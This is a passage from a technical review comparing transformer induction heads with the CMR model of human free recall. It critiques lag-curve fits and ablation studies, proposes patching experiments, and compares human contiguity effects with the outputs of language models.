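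Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR fits a duplicate-token head in GPT-2 well, even though the head's curve peaks at lag 0. They take this as a sign that CMR captures more than the usual definition of an induction head, and they speculate that some heads with low CMR distances and low matching scores carry information about several future tokens. But in their derivation, a duplicate-token head corresponds only to CMR's first step, which finds the earlier occurrence, while the fit compares the head with CMR's full output. We therefore can't infer from a low CMR distance which part of CMR, if any, the head implements.

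The lag curve also doesn't show what a head does with the tokens it attends to. In the earlier hackathon report, Li found that GPT-2's head L5H8 had a recall-like curve but a matching score of roughly zero and a negative copying score, meaning it tends to lower the logits of the tokens it attends to, the opposite of recalling them. Three heads in the next layer also had recall-like curves but matching scores near zero.

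A low CMR distance means that a head's scores peak at or just after the earlier occurrence and fall away from that peak in a certain pattern, so a head whose scores peak four places away would fit badly. It would be hard to infer a mechanism from this even in a small model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models.

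### How the softmax changes a lag curve

The fits use attention scores, and the softmax can turn a gentle slope in the scores into a single spike in the weights. The table below shows the same CMR curve (β = 0.7, γ = 0.5) at two scales. Across the eleven lags, the scores span a range of 2 in the first case and 7.5 in the second. The weights are shares of the attention within those eleven positions, only some of which appear in the table.

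| Lag | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, small range | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 4% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Score, large range | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Weight | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 7% | 83% | 7% | 0.1% |

The second head's scores are 3.75 times the first's, so the two sets have the same shape, and CMR fits them equally well because its scale is free. But the first head gathers information from the whole neighbourhood, while the second mostly copies the next word. The forward asymmetry, measured as the ratio of the weight at +1 to the weight at −1, is about 3 for the first head and about 70 for the second.

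Both ranges are realistic. Li estimated that the probabilities in human lag-CRPs differ by a factor of 5 to 10, or a range of 1.6 to 2.3 in scores. In L5H1, Li found a gap of 7.5 between the score at lag 0 and those at other lags, or a factor of about 1,800. Many other heads with recall-like curves had ranges closer to the human one, so L5H1 may be an extreme case. Still, it is the paper's first example of a human-like curve, and its matching score of 0.96 means that all words other than the next one combined receive at most 4% of the counted attention, so the resemblance to human recall that is visible in its scores is almost absent from its weights.

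This also complicates the comparison of β values. Researchers estimate a person's β from the words the person recalls, after any competition between words, but they estimate a head's β from scores before that competition takes place. A person and a head with the same β could therefore behave very differently.

Training seems to widen the gap. In the middle layers of Pythia-70m, the smallest Pythia model, the fitted scale rose during training while β settled in the human range. A higher scale concentrates attention and makes the neighbouring words matter less. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores and human recall differ in scale. They suggest that transformers may gain little from adjusting the scale within attention layers, that the range may depend on the training data and the prompt, or that human memory has to serve purposes other than predicting the next word.

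Fitting CMR to the attention weights would allow a fairer comparison with human lag-CRPs. At the least, the range of scores should be reported along with the distance. Using weights would also introduce a problem, because many heads send most of their attention to the first token when there is no match, as L5H1 does throughout the first copy of the list, and this would shrink the rest of the curve.

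### Removing the most CMR-like heads

The published paper added an ablation experiment that used natural text to test heads selected using random word lists. In GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen-7B, Ji-An and colleagues disabled either the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distance or the same number of randomly chosen heads. They then ran each model on 2,000 passages of web text, each at least 512 tokens long, and measured in-context learning with Olsson and colleagues' score, which is based on how much the loss falls.

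In most models, removing the CMR-like heads left in-context learning worse by this measure than removing the random ones did. The effect was clearest in models that already showed strong in-context learning, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The intact Pythia models scored close to zero, either because they are weaker at in-context learning or because the test passages differed from their training data.

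Ji-An and colleagues describe the CMR-like heads as "essential" to in-context learning, but the evidence supports a narrower claim because, as mentioned earlier, other heads may compensate and some other property of these heads may matter. The obvious candidate is induction itself. Strong induction heads tend to have low CMR distances, and Olsson and colleagues had already linked them to this measure of in-context learning. Removing a group that contains many of them should therefore impair in-context learning whether or not the shape of their lag curves matters.

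The random heads are also an imperfect control because they can come from any layer, while CMR-like heads cluster in the middle and late layers. Moreover, disabling 10% of a model's heads can impair it whichever heads are chosen. In the serial recall task that Bajaj and colleagues gave to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling 100 of the model's 1,024 heads at random cut the probability of moving to the next item from 0.98 to 0.21, though none of the 100 was among the 300 strongest induction heads. Disabling the top 100 induction heads cut it to 0.12. The researchers had found a large difference between random and induction heads when they disabled 50, but it nearly disappeared at 100.

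### Later studies and the missing control

Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has used the lag curve more than the CMR fit. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch and applied the same averaging formula to a list of 500 tokens, shown twice, in ten random orders. They then selected the heads whose scores peaked at lag +1 among lags from −10 to +10. In a GPT-2 small trained on Wikipedia text, 20 of the 144 heads qualified.

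These heads reproduced only the forward half of the human contiguity effect, since their scores declined gradually over positive lags but not over negative ones. Mistry and colleagues fitted an exponential decay to the forward side and found an average time constant of 3.1 tokens, with most heads between 2 and 4. At 3.1, the score falls to about 37% of its initial value over 3.1 positions, after subtracting a general preference for recent tokens.

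In CMR with γ = 0, the support for later words shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step, so a time constant of 3.1 tokens gives a ρ of about 0.72 and a β of about 0.69. Time constants from 2 to 4 tokens give β values from 0.80 down to 0.63. These values agree well with those that Ji-An and colleagues obtained by a different method. Ji-An and colleagues call the values human-like because fits of CMR to human data give similar numbers, whereas Mistry and colleagues see a contrast with people, whose contiguity effect extends over much longer intervals than a few items. CMR with a single β also predicts a rapid decline, so a head can match CMR in this respect and still differ from human memory.

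The result also depended on the training data. When Mistry and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on larger samples of web text, the curves often had complex shapes over a wide range of lags, and the researchers did not estimate a time constant. A fit limited to five positions on either side would miss most of that structure.

The later ablations mainly support the role of induction. Mistry and colleagues disabled the 5% or so of heads with the highest induction scores, and the preference for nearby words in the model's output disappeared. Removing control heads from the same layers had much less effect, so the heads' position in the network is unlikely to explain the result. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) used Ji-An and colleagues' method to score heads for induction in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, then compared removing the highest-scoring heads with removing random ones. Removing the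 top 50 or 100 greatly weakened the models' tendency to predict the next word on the list.

Bajaj and colleagues see the sharp preference for lag +1 as specific to transformers rather than a reproduction of human memory. *Temporal coding in neural populations*, a short summary of this work from Indiana University, adds that most heads show little lag structure and that a small group in the later layers produces the effect. These follow-ups all come from the same research group at the university, so they are independent of the original paper but not of one another.

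None of these experiments compares CMR-like heads with induction heads matched for strength. Such a test would pair heads from the same layers with equal matching and copying scores, one with a low CMR distance and one with a high distance, then disable each set separately. If disabling the CMR-like set hurt performance more, the shape of the lag curve would matter in addition to induction strength. If the effects were equal, CMR distance would add nothing to the induction score as a guide to which heads matter.

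A more direct experiment would leave the heads in place and block only their attention to the neighbours of the next word, at lags such as −1, +2 and +3. If the heads perform only plain induction, the model's predictions should change little. If Ji-An and colleagues are right, the loss should rise, especially where the next word is hard to retrieve and the model would have to rely on the words around it.

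## Whether trained models wire induction heads as the recall model predicts

In the mapping by Ji-An and colleagues, CMR corresponds to an induction head that works by Q-composition. This is CMR's most specific prediction about a transformer's circuits. If trained models use K-composition instead, CMR may still summarise their attention heads' lag curves well, because a lag curve shows where a head attends but not how it finds that position. CMR would, however, be wrong about the mechanism that produces the curves.

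### Two routes from A to B

After the sequence A B C A, the model should predict B. Both wirings use two heads, and in both, the second head (the induction head) attends from position 4 to position 2 and copies B. The wirings differ in what the first head does.

In K-composition, a previous-token head marks B as "preceded by A" before the second A arrives. The induction head's query at the second A then matches that mark.

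Q-composition starts at the second A, where a duplicate-token head copies the position of the first A into the residual stream. The induction head then attends to the next position, which holds B. B doesn't need to be marked as following A, because its key only has to encode its own position.

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| First head | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head |
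| Where its output matters | At B | At the second A |
| What it copies | The identity of the first A | The position of the first A |
| What the induction head matches | The current token with the token before B | The copied position, plus one, with B's position |

CMR follows the right-hand column, with temporal context in place of position.

Q-composition in this form needs a position code in the residual stream, since otherwise the duplicate-token head has nothing to copy. GPT-2 adds a position code to every token's embedding before the first layer. Most newer models, including Pythia, Qwen, Mistral and Llama, use rotary embeddings, which encode position only inside each attention head, by rotating the queries and keys. Eleven of the twelve models to which Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR use rotary embeddings. Their later layers might build a position code, and a circuit that used a context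 made of earlier words, as CMR does, wouldn't need one. But the simple version of the circuit isn't available to these models from the first layer, whereas a previous-token head is easy to build with rotary embeddings.

### What small models learn

Ji-An and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elhage and colleagues and a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues for the discovery of both wirings in two-layer attention-only models. According to Olsson and colleagues, every induction head in the 2021 study's small models relies on a match between the current token and the token before the attended one, and information about that preceding token arrives mainly by K-composition. But the models in the 2021 and 2024 studies keep position out of the residual stream, so they could not have learned to copy positions. They therefore don't show which wiring a model would learn if both were possible.

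Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make K-composition unnecessary. They gave each head one extra trainable number, α, which mixes each key with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. B's key can then include information about A without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier in training. Shifted keys are therefore enough for induction, and training exploits them when they come for free. An ordinary model might still get the same result through its queries.

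More recent work on small models also points to K-composition. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reduces the training of its toy transformer to 19 numbers. Three grew larger than the rest, and together they form a K-composition circuit. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than before. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the induction circuit of a small language model as two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token, with no duplicate-token head.

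### Previous-token heads in pretrained models

GPT-2 is the main exception in the early work. Olsson and colleagues briefly report evidence that some of its induction heads use the Q-composition circuit described above, which they call pointer arithmetic. Li later tried to tell the two wirings apart in GPT-2 small, but the results were inconclusive.

The most relevant numbers for larger models come from Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which studied three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are standard transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu tested the models on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each sequence contained a pair A B and ended with a second A, and the model was correct if it ranked B first. Xu then disabled all the heads that attended very selectively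 to the previous token.

| Model | Previous-token heads disabled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

K-composition predicts this collapse, and Xu interprets it that way. But the zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. The models rarely solved the task even when intact, so there was little accuracy to lose. The random-head results are also identical, in all three models, to those in Xu's separate experiment that disabled three or four induction heads. Xu probably reused them, in which case the control disabled fewer heads, in different layers. Results can also depend heavily on which random heads are chosen. In a related check on Pythia 1B, accuracy after disabling 11 random heads ranged from 0.65% to 36% over nine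 draws.

In OLMo and OLMoE, some of the previous-token heads were among the induction heads that Xu had identified, so disabling them directly damaged the second step of the circuit. Pythia 1B had no such overlap, so it gives the clearest evidence. Even there, disabling a whole head removes everything it contributes to keys, queries, values and MLPs, so the result shows that previous-token heads matter for induction, but not that they matter through the keys.

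Individual previous-token heads may matter much less than individual induction heads. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and an accuracy of 16.1%, disabling any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while disabling any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most one. Several previous-token heads may supply the same information, or the induction heads may have received their input from heads other than these three. Either way, a test of K-composition should cover all the previous-token heads at once.

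### Duplicate-token heads and changes during training

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when most of the improvement in in-context learning also occurs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) report in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation with only batch size and context size predicts when the heads form, whatever the size of the model. They also found that formation depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens repeat in the training data and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. Both wirings help a model predict repeated pairs, so these results don't favour either.

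The set of induction heads doesn't stay fixed after that. Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed the same three billion-parameter models through up to ten saved versions each. Of the heads that met the criterion for induction either when such heads first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third met it at both points. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training examples that promote induction heads, found that induction scores mostly changed in the same direction across heads in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, whereas in one with 160 million, some heads grew stronger as others weakened.

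One of these changes bears directly on CMR. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads. One of them, L6H1, initially gave the correct next token 156 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. By the end of training, that ratio had fallen to about 1, while the ratio for the earlier copy of the current token was 226. Disabling L6H1 still lowered accuracy on the induction task by 3.1 percentage points. Another head, L3H15, was a duplicate-token head throughout training. Disabling it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. Since the intact model was right only 4% to 5% of the time, L3H15 accounted for around two-thirds of its correct answers.

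Xu concludes that detecting the duplicate is a step in the induction circuit. Q-composition includes this step and K-composition does not, so Xu's result is the best evidence that a recent language model uses the wiring CMR implies. But the result could have other explanations. OLMoE uses rotary embeddings, so the duplicate-token head has no ready-made position code to copy. It might copy A's identity instead, which would strengthen the query of an induction head that matches "preceded by A". OLMoE also lost nearly all its accuracy when Xu disabled its previous-token heads, as K-composition predicts, so it may use both wirings or a mixture. It is also a fragile model to test by disabling heads, because disabling four random ones from the layers that contain its induction heads cut accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%.

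The mere presence of duplicate-token heads is even weaker evidence, because models have other uses for them. After "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to", a model should predict Anna rather than Tom. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a duplicate-token head in the circuit for this task that attends from the second mention of a name to the first. Its output feeds an inhibition head, which stops later heads from attending to the repeated name and so helps the model avoid predicting it. An induction head instead uses a repeated word to find the next one.

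Q-composition doesn't always involve a duplicate-token head either. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text rather than always predicting the next one. The token at the hidden position can't supply a query, so the model must build one from a neighbour. The paper splits each induction head's attention score into contributions from the token embedding, the position embedding and each first-layer head. The largest contribution on both the query and key sides came from a head that attends to a neighbouring token. These models therefore combine Q-composition and K-composition without the retrieval step that CMR describes.

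### Replacing one contribution at a time

A fairer test of CMR could use the same kind of decomposition. An experimenter could change only what a head contributes to an induction head's keys or queries, instead of disabling the whole head.

The test needs a second prompt, D B C A, in which an unrelated word replaces the first A. In this prompt, the previous-token head marks B as "preceded by D", and the duplicate-token head at the final A finds no earlier copy. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then runs A B C A again with one of two substitutions:

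$$k_B = W_K\,(x_B - h_B + h'_B), \qquad q_A = W_Q\,(x_A - g_A + g'_A).$$

Here $x_B$ and $x_A$ are the residual streams at B and the second A, $h_B$ is the previous-token head's output at B, and $g_A$ is the duplicate-token head's output at the second A. Primes mark outputs from the second prompt. The first substitution changes only the induction head's key at B, and the second changes only its query. If the model has several heads of the same type, the experimenter should replace their outputs together.

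K-composition predicts that the first substitution will destroy the match with B and the second will have no effect. Q-composition with a position code predicts the reverse. CMR's predictions are less simple because its query contains both the current word and the context that the word retrieves. In the five-word example from the derivation of CMR, if the third word is A and the fourth is B, with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, the support for B is 0.71.

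| Replaced contribution | K-composition | Q-composition with a position code | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, in B's key | Match with B lost | No change | 0.71 falls to 0.36, if this head supplies the latest word in B's context |
| Duplicate-token head, in the query | No change | Match with B lost | 0.71 falls to 0.35, and support for words before A falls to zero |

The condition in the first row matters because damage through the keys would not by itself refute CMR. Ji-An and colleagues treat the context as a position embedding, and under that interpretation changing the previous-token head should have no effect. But CMR's contexts consist of earlier words, which some part of the transformer has to collect, and a previous-token head is an obvious candidate.

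The second row is a better test. In CMR, support for the words before A comes entirely from the retrieved context, so removing the duplicate-token head's contribution should erase the backward half of the lag curve and leave part of the forward half. Neither of the other accounts predicts this. The effect should be larger in heads with a higher fitted γ, and absent when γ is zero. If a head with a high fitted γ kept its whole lag curve after this removal, CMR would be wrong about how that head works, even if its CMR distance were low. The experimenter should compare attention scores as well as weights, since the softmax can turn a large change in score into a small change in weight, or a small change into a large one.

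A variation would show what the duplicate-token head copies. The second prompt could keep the earlier A but move it elsewhere in the list, so that the head's output carries the same identity but a different position. If the induction head uses the position, its attention should move to the word after A's new position. If the duplicate-token head only strengthens the query with A's identity, as it might in OLMoE, attention should stay on B.

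A brief search found no study that replaces these two contributions separately in a pretrained left-to-right language model. In their causal test, Ji-An and colleagues disabled whole heads, which can't separate the two contributions.

### Changing the words before the cue

Even if the duplicate-token head turned out to be essential, it might be retrieving a plain position code rather than the blend of the words before A that CMR predicts. An experimenter can test which it retrieves by changing those words while leaving A in the same place.

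To distinguish CMR from a position code, an experiment has to change only one side of the match between contexts. Editing the prompt from P Q A B C A to R S A B C A changes both sides, because CMR stores the new words in B's context and also retrieves them at the second A. The two contexts match as well as before, so CMR predicts the same curve as a position code. The experimenter can instead take the duplicate-token head's output at the second A in the prompt with R and S, and substitute it into the induction head's query in the prompt with P and Q.

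A position code would be the same in both prompts, so the positional account predicts no change. K-composition also predicts none, since B is still preceded by A. In CMR, the query now contains R and S, while B's stored context contains P and Q. With the same settings as before, the support for B falls from 0.71 to 0.44. With γ = 1, when the retrieved context is the whole cue, it falls from 0.71 to 0.19. The remaining match comes from the start of the list, which both contexts still share, and it would shrink to almost nothing in a longer list.

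CMR also predicts how much each word should matter. With γ = 1, replacing only the word just before A removes 0.35 of the support for B, and replacing only the word before that removes 0.18. The loss roughly halves with each further step back because the word has faded in both contexts. This pattern would help rule out the simpler explanation that the head matches on more than one preceding token, as Olsson and colleagues note some induction heads do. Such a head might also respond to a change in the words before A, but its sensitivity should stop after the few tokens it matches. CMR predicts a gradual decline at a rate set by β, which the experimenter can estimate beforehand from the head's lag curve.

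## Contiguity and forward asymmetry in human recall and in model outputs

An attention head's lag curve shows where the head attends, whereas a person's lag-CRP is calculated from the words they recall. A language model's closest equivalent to recall is the probability it gives each list word as the next token. If transformers retrieve list items as people do, this probability should be higher for several neighbours on both sides of the repeated word, not only for the word that followed it.

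### How people move through a list

Kahana plotted lag-CRPs from six sets of free recall data, in which people heard or read lists of 20 to 40 words at various speeds. The curves were nearly identical. People were about three times as likely to move to an adjacent word as to a remote one, and beyond a lag of 2 the curve sloped only gently. The preference for forward steps was strongest in the first few recalls, then settled at about two to one. Forward steps were also faster, and the pause between two recalled words was shortest when the second had directly followed the first on the list.

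The height of the curve depends on practice. The peak is typically a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 (Healey, 2018, *Temporal contiguity in incidentally encoded memories*), but in one multi-list study it was only about 0.15 on people's first list and had doubled by their twelfth.

Much of the recent evidence comes from the Penn Electrophysiology of Encoding and Retrieval Study (PEERS), a large free recall dataset whose participants returned for many sessions. This gave researchers enough data to plot a curve for each person, and almost everyone showed a contiguity effect. An average curve alone could not show this, because a few people who recite every list in order and many who jump around at random could together produce a moderate peak that describes none of them.

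Contiguity also appears beyond word lists. Healey, Long and Kahana (2019), in *Contiguity in episodic memory*, review 34 findings about what makes the effect larger or smaller. They report the effect in recognition tests, word pairs and memories of people's own lives, over intervals from minutes to years, and argue that memory represents distance in time roughly the same way at every scale.

An experiment with 294 students at Syracuse University measured contiguity both within and across word lists. The students studied and recalled 48 lists of ten words, starting a new list about every 49 seconds. To discourage rehearsal, the researchers had them judge whether each word was concrete or abstract. The students then took a surprise final recall test on all the lists. When they moved from one list to another in this test, they favoured lists they had studied close together in time, more than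 in 10,000 random reshufflings of the same recalled words. By the most conservative estimate, the effect reached across six lists, or about 300 seconds, roughly 100 times its range within a list. Students preferred to move forwards within lists but showed no marked asymmetry across them.

Forward asymmetry also depends on the task. After studying the pair A–B, people can recall A from B about as well as B from A. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, used word cues to test recall of triples and longer lists, and found that forward recall was better in both. Cued recall is closer than free recall to most experiments on language models, because the experimenter supplies the cue in those experiments too.

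### Whether contiguity comes from strategy

In 2016 the psychologist Douglas Hintzman argued that contiguity may come from how people approach list-learning tasks. People who know a memory test is coming may turn the words into a story or imagine them along a familiar route, and both strategies preserve the order. They may also notice that a new word is similar to a recent one and link the two. If this is the whole explanation, CMR describes a habit of laboratory participants rather than a basic property of memory, which would make it a strange source of predictions about transformers.

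Healey tested the objection on more than 3,500 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants saw 16 words and considered whether each object would fit in a shoebox. The analysis included 290 people who knew that a memory test would follow and 339 who did not. The group that expected the test recalled 46% of the words and showed a small contiguity effect, with a peak of about 0.12. The other group recalled 40%, and its curve was nearly flat.

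Poorer memory doesn't explain the difference. In a second experiment, participants imagined moving each object through their front door. Both groups then recalled 47% of the words, but contiguity was still statistically undetectable in the group that had not expected a test.

Two further experiments were less favourable to Hintzman. Healey gave new groups five other judgement tasks, such as deciding whether a word referred to something living, without warning them of a test. All five tasks produced contiguity. The effect was largest when people had to work each new word into a continuing mental film, which fits Hintzman's idea that noticing links between words contributes to contiguity. In the other four tasks the average effect was only 0.16 standard deviations above zero, and Healey calculated that detecting it reliably would take about 510 people per group. With groups of that size, a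 task almost identical to the shoebox one also produced contiguity, so the first two experiments had probably been too small to detect it.

Strategy can therefore make the effect much larger, but some contiguity remains without it. These results are also difficult to reconcile with CMR. In CMR, the context that helps people recall a word also favours its neighbours, so good recall and strong contiguity should go together, but they were almost unrelated across Healey's 12 conditions.

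There is other evidence for automatic encoding. *Incidentally Encoded Temporal Associations Produce Priming in Implicit Memory* reports that temporal associations formed unintentionally affect even tests that don't ask people to remember anything. In *Time is of the essence*, a task designed to encourage recall by location still produced more clustering by time than by place. But experimenters can greatly weaken temporal clustering, and Hong, Gunn and colleagues (2024) describe its elimination in *The modulation and elimination of temporal organization in free recall*.

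Studies of everyday memory avoid list-learning strategies, but their results can have other explanations. Uitvlugt and Healey, in *Remembering the 2016 Election Campaign*, found that closeness in time predicted the order in which people recalled campaign events. In *The dynamics of memory retrieval for internal mentation*, people who took a walk of about 25 minutes and later recalled their thoughts reported 83% of them in chronological order. But one campaign event often causes the next, and walkers can use their route to guide recall, so temporal context may not be responsible for either result.

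### GPT-2 models trained from scratch

Mistry and colleagues selected GPT-2 heads that peaked at lag +1. In most of these heads, the forward slope in attention scores spanned two to four tokens. The range was similar in the larger GPT-2 medium, though a few heads with much wider curves raised that model's average to 12.1 tokens.

The researchers also varied the strength of the position embeddings. The average range was 2.0 tokens at half the usual strength, 3.1 at the usual strength and 3.8 at one and a half times the usual strength. It was 29 tokens with no position embeddings and 34 at double strength. The 29-token figure probably means little, because only six of the model's 144 heads qualified, and about seven would qualify by chance if every head peaked at a random one of the 21 lags considered.

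Even at the normal strength, the gradual slope may come from weak induction heads. In GPT-2 small trained on Wikipedia text, the selected heads' average induction score was 0.0024, up from 0.0007 before training. With ten billion tokens of web text, the score reached 0.05, but the curves then had the more complex shapes, for which Mistry and colleagues did not estimate a range. The most human-like forward slopes therefore came from the models in which induction was least developed.

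Mistry and colleagues tested the models' outputs with a list of 500 common tokens in random order. They repeated the middle token at the end and recorded the probability of each list token coming next. For example, after G R D B T H M B, T is at lag +1 and D is at lag −1. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold. This higher probability is the preference for nearby words that disappeared when they disabled the strongest induction heads.

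The outputs resembled human recall less than the attention scores did. The scores sloped gradually over several tokens, while the outputs strongly favored a single token, as we would expect if the softmax exaggerates differences between scores.

### Larger models from four families

Bajaj and colleagues gave the same test to four larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested both the base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned one, trained further to follow requests. Each 501-token prompt contained 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of the 251st. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders so that associations between particular words, such as "blue" and "sky", would cancel out.

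Five of the eight models gave the highest probability to the word at lag +1. Base Mistral peaked at lag 0, so it favoured repeating the cue word, and both versions of Llama were nearly flat. The table shows the probability at lag +1 after the researchers disabled different sets of heads. It starts with one disabled head because the researchers do not list values for the intact instruction-tuned models.

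| Model | Peak | One induction head disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | Nearly flat | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0017 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | +1 | 0.0430 | 0.0142 | 0.0687 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | +1 | 0.0042 | 0.0002 | 0.0059 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | +1 | 0.0035 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
| Llama, base | Nearly flat | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0093 |
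| Mistral, base | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen, base | +1 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 |
| Gemma, base | +1 | 0.0676 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |

If a model spread all its probability evenly over the list words, each word would get 0.002. Llama's values are lower than that, so it must have given most of its probability to tokens that weren't on the list. A human lag-CRP counts only moves between list words, and its probabilities add up to one at each step. For a fair comparison, we would have to divide each model's probability for a list word by its total for all the list words.

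Instruction tuning changed the spike at lag +1 much more than it changed the heads' attention. From the base to the instruction-tuned version, Mistral's probability at lag +1 rose about 70-fold and Gemma's fell to about a twentieth. But the average induction score went only from 0.54 to 0.50 in Mistral and from 0.45 to 0.48 in Gemma. So something other than the strength of induction must help determine whether a model outputs the next list word.

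### What the ablations show

In instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability at lag +1 fell from 0.0042 with one induction head disabled to 0.0002 with 100 disabled. It also fell sharply in the other models that had a clear spike. In base Gemma, most of the drop came between 20 and 30 disabled heads, when the probability fell from 0.053 to 0.002.

Disabling random heads usually made the spike larger instead. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally counteract the tendency to continue the list. In base Gemma, the one exception, disabling 50 random heads roughly halved the probability at lag +1, and disabling 100 removed more than 90% of it. General damage could therefore explain much of base Gemma's loss at 100 heads, but not the losses in Qwen or Mistral.

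The heads responsible seem to be spread through the network. Disabling induction heads only in the upper half of the layers, or only in the lower half, reduced the probability less than disabling the same number across all layers. Giving the heads uniform attention also had a weaker effect than disabling them.

These results are less informative than they appear because the way the researchers chose the heads partly guaranteed them. A head's induction score is the average attention weight it gives to the word at lag +1, so the experiment removes the heads that attend most to the next word, then checks whether the model still predicts the next word. The experiment could still have failed, because a head can attend to a word without raising its probability and other heads can compensate for the ones removed. The result is good evidence that induction heads contribute to the spike, but not that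 they do so by retrieving a temporal context.

The random heads are also an extreme comparison, because Bajaj and colleagues drew them only from outside the 300 heads with the highest induction scores. A stricter control would use heads that are in the same layers and copy tokens equally strongly but attend to other positions. Mistry and colleagues did match layers, so their smaller models are better evidence on this point.

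Some of the numbers need checking. Average induction scores range from 0.26 to 0.54 and vary little between heads. Read literally, these scores mean that a typical head gives between a quarter and a half of its attention to a single word in a prompt of 2,000 tokens. That would be surprising, because only a minority of heads in the same group's GPT-2 models even peaked at lag +1. The scores may be on a different scale from the one the formula implies, in which case the ranking of heads could still be correct. For base Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the probabilities with 250 and 300 heads disabled match those with 150 and 200 to five decimal places, for both induction heads and random heads, so the largest ablations probably contain an error.

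### Recall with worked examples

A prompt that contains only a list and a repeated word includes no instruction to continue the list. People in memory experiments do receive instructions, and Mistry and colleagues mention this difference as one reason not to draw direct parallels with human memory. Bajaj and colleagues' serial recall task comes closer to giving instructions, because worked examples in the prompt show the model what to do.

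Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 different letters. A copy followed every list except the last, which the model had to copy. The measure is closer to a human lag-CRP because it is based on the sequence the model recalls.

With these examples, instruction-tuned Llama moved to the next letter with a probability of 0.98, although its curve on the bare list was nearly flat. Mistral and Gemma, which had the largest spikes on the bare list, did not reliably learn the task. The spike is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can recall a sequence in order. Healey found something similar in people. Their contiguity on a first list depended heavily on whether they expected a test, even when they remembered the same number of words. The two model tasks also differ in list length and material, so the examples may not be the only reason Llama improved.

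Disabling induction heads usually harms serial recall more than disabling random heads, but the result depends on how many are disabled, so a comparison at a single number can be misleading. In instruction-tuned Qwen, disabling 50 induction heads cut the probability of moving to the next letter from 0.97 to zero, while with 50 random heads disabled it was 1.00. With 100 heads disabled, however, the probability was lower for the random set (0.00) than for the induction set (0.25). In base Llama, it was slightly lower for the random set at 25 heads (0.46 against 0.54) and clearly lower for the induction set at 100 (0.10 against 0.50).

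The task is also useful for testing memory models because its lists draw on only 25 letters. Any given letter appears in about five of the nine earlier lists, and each of those lists appears twice, so the letter has about ten earlier occurrences besides the one in the current list. Different letters usually follow these occurrences, so an induction head that matched only the current letter would not favour the right occurrence. A model that succeeds must favour the most recent list or also match several preceding letters.

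People have the same problem when they study many lists and must recall only the latest, and temporal context is one proposed solution. In CMR with β below 1, the context still contains traces of the letters before the current one, which could help identify the right list. Bajaj and colleagues did not test whether the models use anything like this, and a general preference for recent text might be enough to identify the list.

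### Human and model curves side by side

| | People in free recall | Selected heads in GPT-2 models | Outputs of 7B to 9B models after a bare list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Moves of each lag, out of those possible | Average attention score | Average probability of the next token |
| Width | Peak at neighbouring words, gentle slope beyond a lag of 2 | Gradual fall, mostly over 2 to 4 tokens | A spike at lag +1 in most models |
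| Height of the peak | Typically 0.3 to 0.5 | Not a probability | From below 0.001 to about 0.07 |
| Backward recall | About half as likely as forward recall for neighbouring words | No gradual fall at negative lags | No peak at lag −1 |
| Range | From seconds to years, depending on the task | A few tokens in most heads | One token |
| Instructions | Recall the words in any order | None | None |
| Source of the cue | The participant's last recalled word | The experimenter | The experimenter |

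Human recall and the models' outputs are alike mainly in favoring forward steps. However, people also make many backward steps, while the models' outputs show almost only the forward step.

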